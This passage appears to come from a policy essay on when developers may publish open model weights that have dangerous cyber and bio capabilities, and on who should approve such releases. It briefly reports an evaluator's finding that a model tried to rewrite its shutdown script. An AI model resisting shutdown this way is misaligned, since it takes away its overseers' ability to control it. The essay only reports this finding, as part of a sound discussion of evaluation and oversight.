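To use this ground, a developer has to show that attackers can already download the other model and that it is equally useful for the particular crime. Testers should modify both models as an attacker would before comparing them, and should also compare what they cost to run.

OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss came fairly close to this standard, though OpenAI modified only its own model. OpenAI did not need an exception, because it had judged gpt-oss to be below its danger threshold. If it had judged the model to be above the threshold, the similar scores of other open models would have been a reasonable argument for publishing it.

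Z.ai could not have used the same argument for GLM-5.3. The obvious substitute was Kimi K3, whose weights had come out a few weeks earlier, but K3 was much worse at building attacks. Even if K3 had scored as well, the argument might have failed because K3 needs so many accelerators. An equally capable model that ran on a single accelerator would reach many people who could never have used K3.

The benefits of publishing shrink along with the added risk. The remaining benefits are mainly competition between developers and whatever the new model does better. A developer that relies on this ground has therefore shown that its decision matters less, but not that publishing will do much good.

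### When each developer cites the other

Developers may be tempted to count models that a rival is about to publish. Suppose that companies A and B each have a model with the same dangerous skill. Society suffers 100 units of harm if either company publishes, and no more if both do. Each release also brings 5 units of benefit. The table shows the result for society.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
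|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0 | −95 |
| **A publishes** | −95 | −90 |

If A and B each expect the other to publish, each can truthfully write that its own release will add no harm. Both then publish, and society ends up 90 units worse off than if both had waited. Each company has estimated its marginal risk correctly, given what it expected of the other, but neither takes responsibility for the 100 units of harm.

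Even a developer that cared only about society would need to be very sure that its rival will publish before releasing its own model. If q is the chance that the rival publishes, a release does more good than harm only when 5 is greater than 100 × (1 − q), so q must exceed 95 per cent. A rumour or an announced release date rarely justifies that much confidence. A developer should therefore count only weights that people can already download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes a diverse group of Chinese open-weight developers, so a developer could easily find a rival to cite.

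The standard falls over time even if only published weights count. Under DeepSeek's tiers, a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would have been in L3 in April 2026. By November, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was performing about as well in British tests as the later Mythos 5. The same model, just as capable of attacking a hospital, would therefore probably have been in L1 by December and needed no red-line analysis.

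DeepSeek has some justification for relaxing its rule in this case, since withholding a model prevents less harm once a stronger one is public. But other developers could later use DeepSeek's own releases as the reference for theirs, and small increases in risk could add up. DeepSeek may also need to check its reference model often. The day TechNode published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it also reported that Alibaba had opened another model.

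A model can also fall from L3 to L2 because closed models have improved. This is harder to defend, since a better closed model gives attackers nothing to download and its host can still block attackers. DeepSeek could keep its tiers and fix both problems by requiring a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of capability, whatever its rivals have released.

### Defenders need a copy they can run

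Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during its breach is good evidence that defenders sometimes need their own copy of a model. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated in The Next Web, arguing that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both may be right, because a model can be very useful to a company with good engineers and still leave most hospitals worse off.

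A developer that relies on this ground should say what kinds of defenders would use the model and how, and show that the benefit outweighs the added harm. It should also explain why it could not give those defenders copies privately.

The argument for publishing is strongest when too many people need copies for the developer to vet them all or to expect that none will leak the weights. For example, if thousands of volunteer maintainers needed a model that was excellent at repairing common software and only slightly better than existing tools at attacking it, publishing the model could be justified despite some extra attacks.

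The argument fails for the cryptographic abilities of MiniMax's M4. Few enough specialists test and replace cryptographic schemes that MiniMax could give them access directly, and the company already plans to give limited access to Chinese research institutions. Foreign specialists can fairly complain about being left out, but MiniMax or a partner abroad could approve them too. Publishing a model with these abilities would also give them to anyone who wanted to read other people's messages.

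### Durable safeguards and deployed protection

Built-in safeguards remove a threat only if they withstand outsiders' attacks on the exact version the developer plans to publish. A model trained without virology data might pass this test if well-funded testers could not teach it enough virology to help a novice, but no developer has demonstrated this with a model near the frontier.

Hacking is a harder case. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make publishing the weights less risky. This should protect better than training a model to refuse, but the companies would have to show that giving a model ordinary programming practice does not restore the ability. DeepSeek's preference at L2 for measures that still work after release is also sensible, because, as FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* warns,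 once someone shares a way around an open model's safeguards, people can misuse the model indefinitely.

Widely deployed protection can also end a threat. Suppose a model is dangerous mainly because it can exploit a particular group of browser flaws. If automatic updates have removed those flaws from nearly every computer, and the model fails without its safeguards against the machines that likely victims use, the developer can publish the model after checking that it cannot easily find new flaws of the same kind.

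This ground for publishing clearly fails for a model that could exploit the thousands of unrepaired flaws in open-source software, or for one that could help start a pandemic when the main defence is a vaccine nobody has made.

### Who should decide

The developer usually decides whether to publish a model, and it has some advantages in making that decision. It knows how it trained the model, can test the model months before anyone else, and can keep dangerous results confidential. But it also gains or loses money by publishing, and outsiders can check only what it chooses to show them.

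DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek keeps its evaluators organisationally separate from its release managers, which should make it harder for the managers to soften a bad result. But the committee that makes the final decision works for the company. 刘 doubts that developers will always keep self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

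DeepSeek's earlier conduct gives some reason for caution. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company appeared to have done no safety testing before releasing V3.2. DeepSeek's new policy is a large improvement on paper, and its recent use of an outside evaluator suggests that its practice is changing too.

DeepSeek commissioned that evaluation from Concordia AI, whose *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms, but Concordia AI gave better evidence of its independence by publishing an embarrassing result about the model's attempts to rewrite its shutdown script.

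Evaluators are still not fully independent, because those that want more work have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Concordia AI also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines, so Concordia AI's tests might miss any risk that the framework misses. A different evaluator could at least check the most important conclusions. An evaluator can only advise the developer unless the developer has agreed to wait for the results.

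A government can compel a developer to wait. It may also know more than any company about who is planning attacks, which is the hardest part of the added harm to estimate. But a government might approve a dangerous model to spread its country's technology, or withhold a useful one so that only its own agencies have it. Meinhardt and Nong write that the Chinese government's support has played a substantial role in the development of open-weight models, though there is no guarantee that it will last. A regulator there would be judging an industry that its own government had promoted.

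US policy has a different weakness. The White House's new voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web notes that it reportedly does not so far cover open models, which cannot be recalled once released.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main reason for distrust | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best and can test it earliest | Profits from the decision | Whatever it publishes |
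| Outside evaluator | Can compare several companies' models | Needs the developer's money or access | Its contract, methods and past findings |
| Government | Can enforce a delay and may know more about attackers | Has industrial and military interests | Its reasons, where courts or legislatures can demand them |

Because publication is irreversible, no one party should be able to approve an exception alone. If a developer and an evaluator each wrongly approved 20 per cent of dangerous models, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 4 per cent. Requiring both approvals would also cause more needless delay. If each independently rejected 10 per cent of the models that deserve publication, together they would block 19 per cent.

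The developer's and the outside evaluator's mistakes are independent only if the evaluator does its own tests. If it just reads the developer's results, both may miss the same danger, and the second approval adds little. For most exceptions to the default, the developer's decision and the evaluator's consent should be enough. For a model that might contribute to mass deaths, a public authority should also have to agree, since the people at risk have no other representative in the decision. None of the three should be able to force the others to publish.

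### What to publish about the decision

DeepSeek plans to use each model card, the document that accompanies a release, to list the risks it assessed, summarize the results (including any from outside evaluators), and give its reasons for publishing. Outsiders would learn much more from this than from a bare assurance that the model had passed. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis that an L3 release depends on.

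A developer seeking an exception should also state its grounds, which attackers it considered, and how much harm it expects the release to add. If it cites another model, it should name the version and the date the weights first became publicly downloadable. If it cites defenders' needs, it should explain why giving them private copies would not be enough. The record should include the number of failed and successful test attacks, the resources the testers had, any disagreement among the reviewers, and the result that would have led them to refuse the exception.

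Developers can base their paperwork on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, with sections on outside evaluators, model reports and record keeping. METR does not present it as ideal, and a developer of open-weight models would have to add the comparison with other downloadable models.

Some evidence, such as the exact prompts that produced a working attack, would help attackers and should stay confidential. The developer can give it to the evaluator and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete file, so that nobody can secretly rewrite the file after an incident.

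The developer should publish the record before the weights, perhaps two weeks earlier, so that other researchers can point out a mistaken comparison while there is still time to act on it. It should also publish its refusals, because outsiders who see only the exceptions it granted cannot tell whether its committee has ever turned one down.
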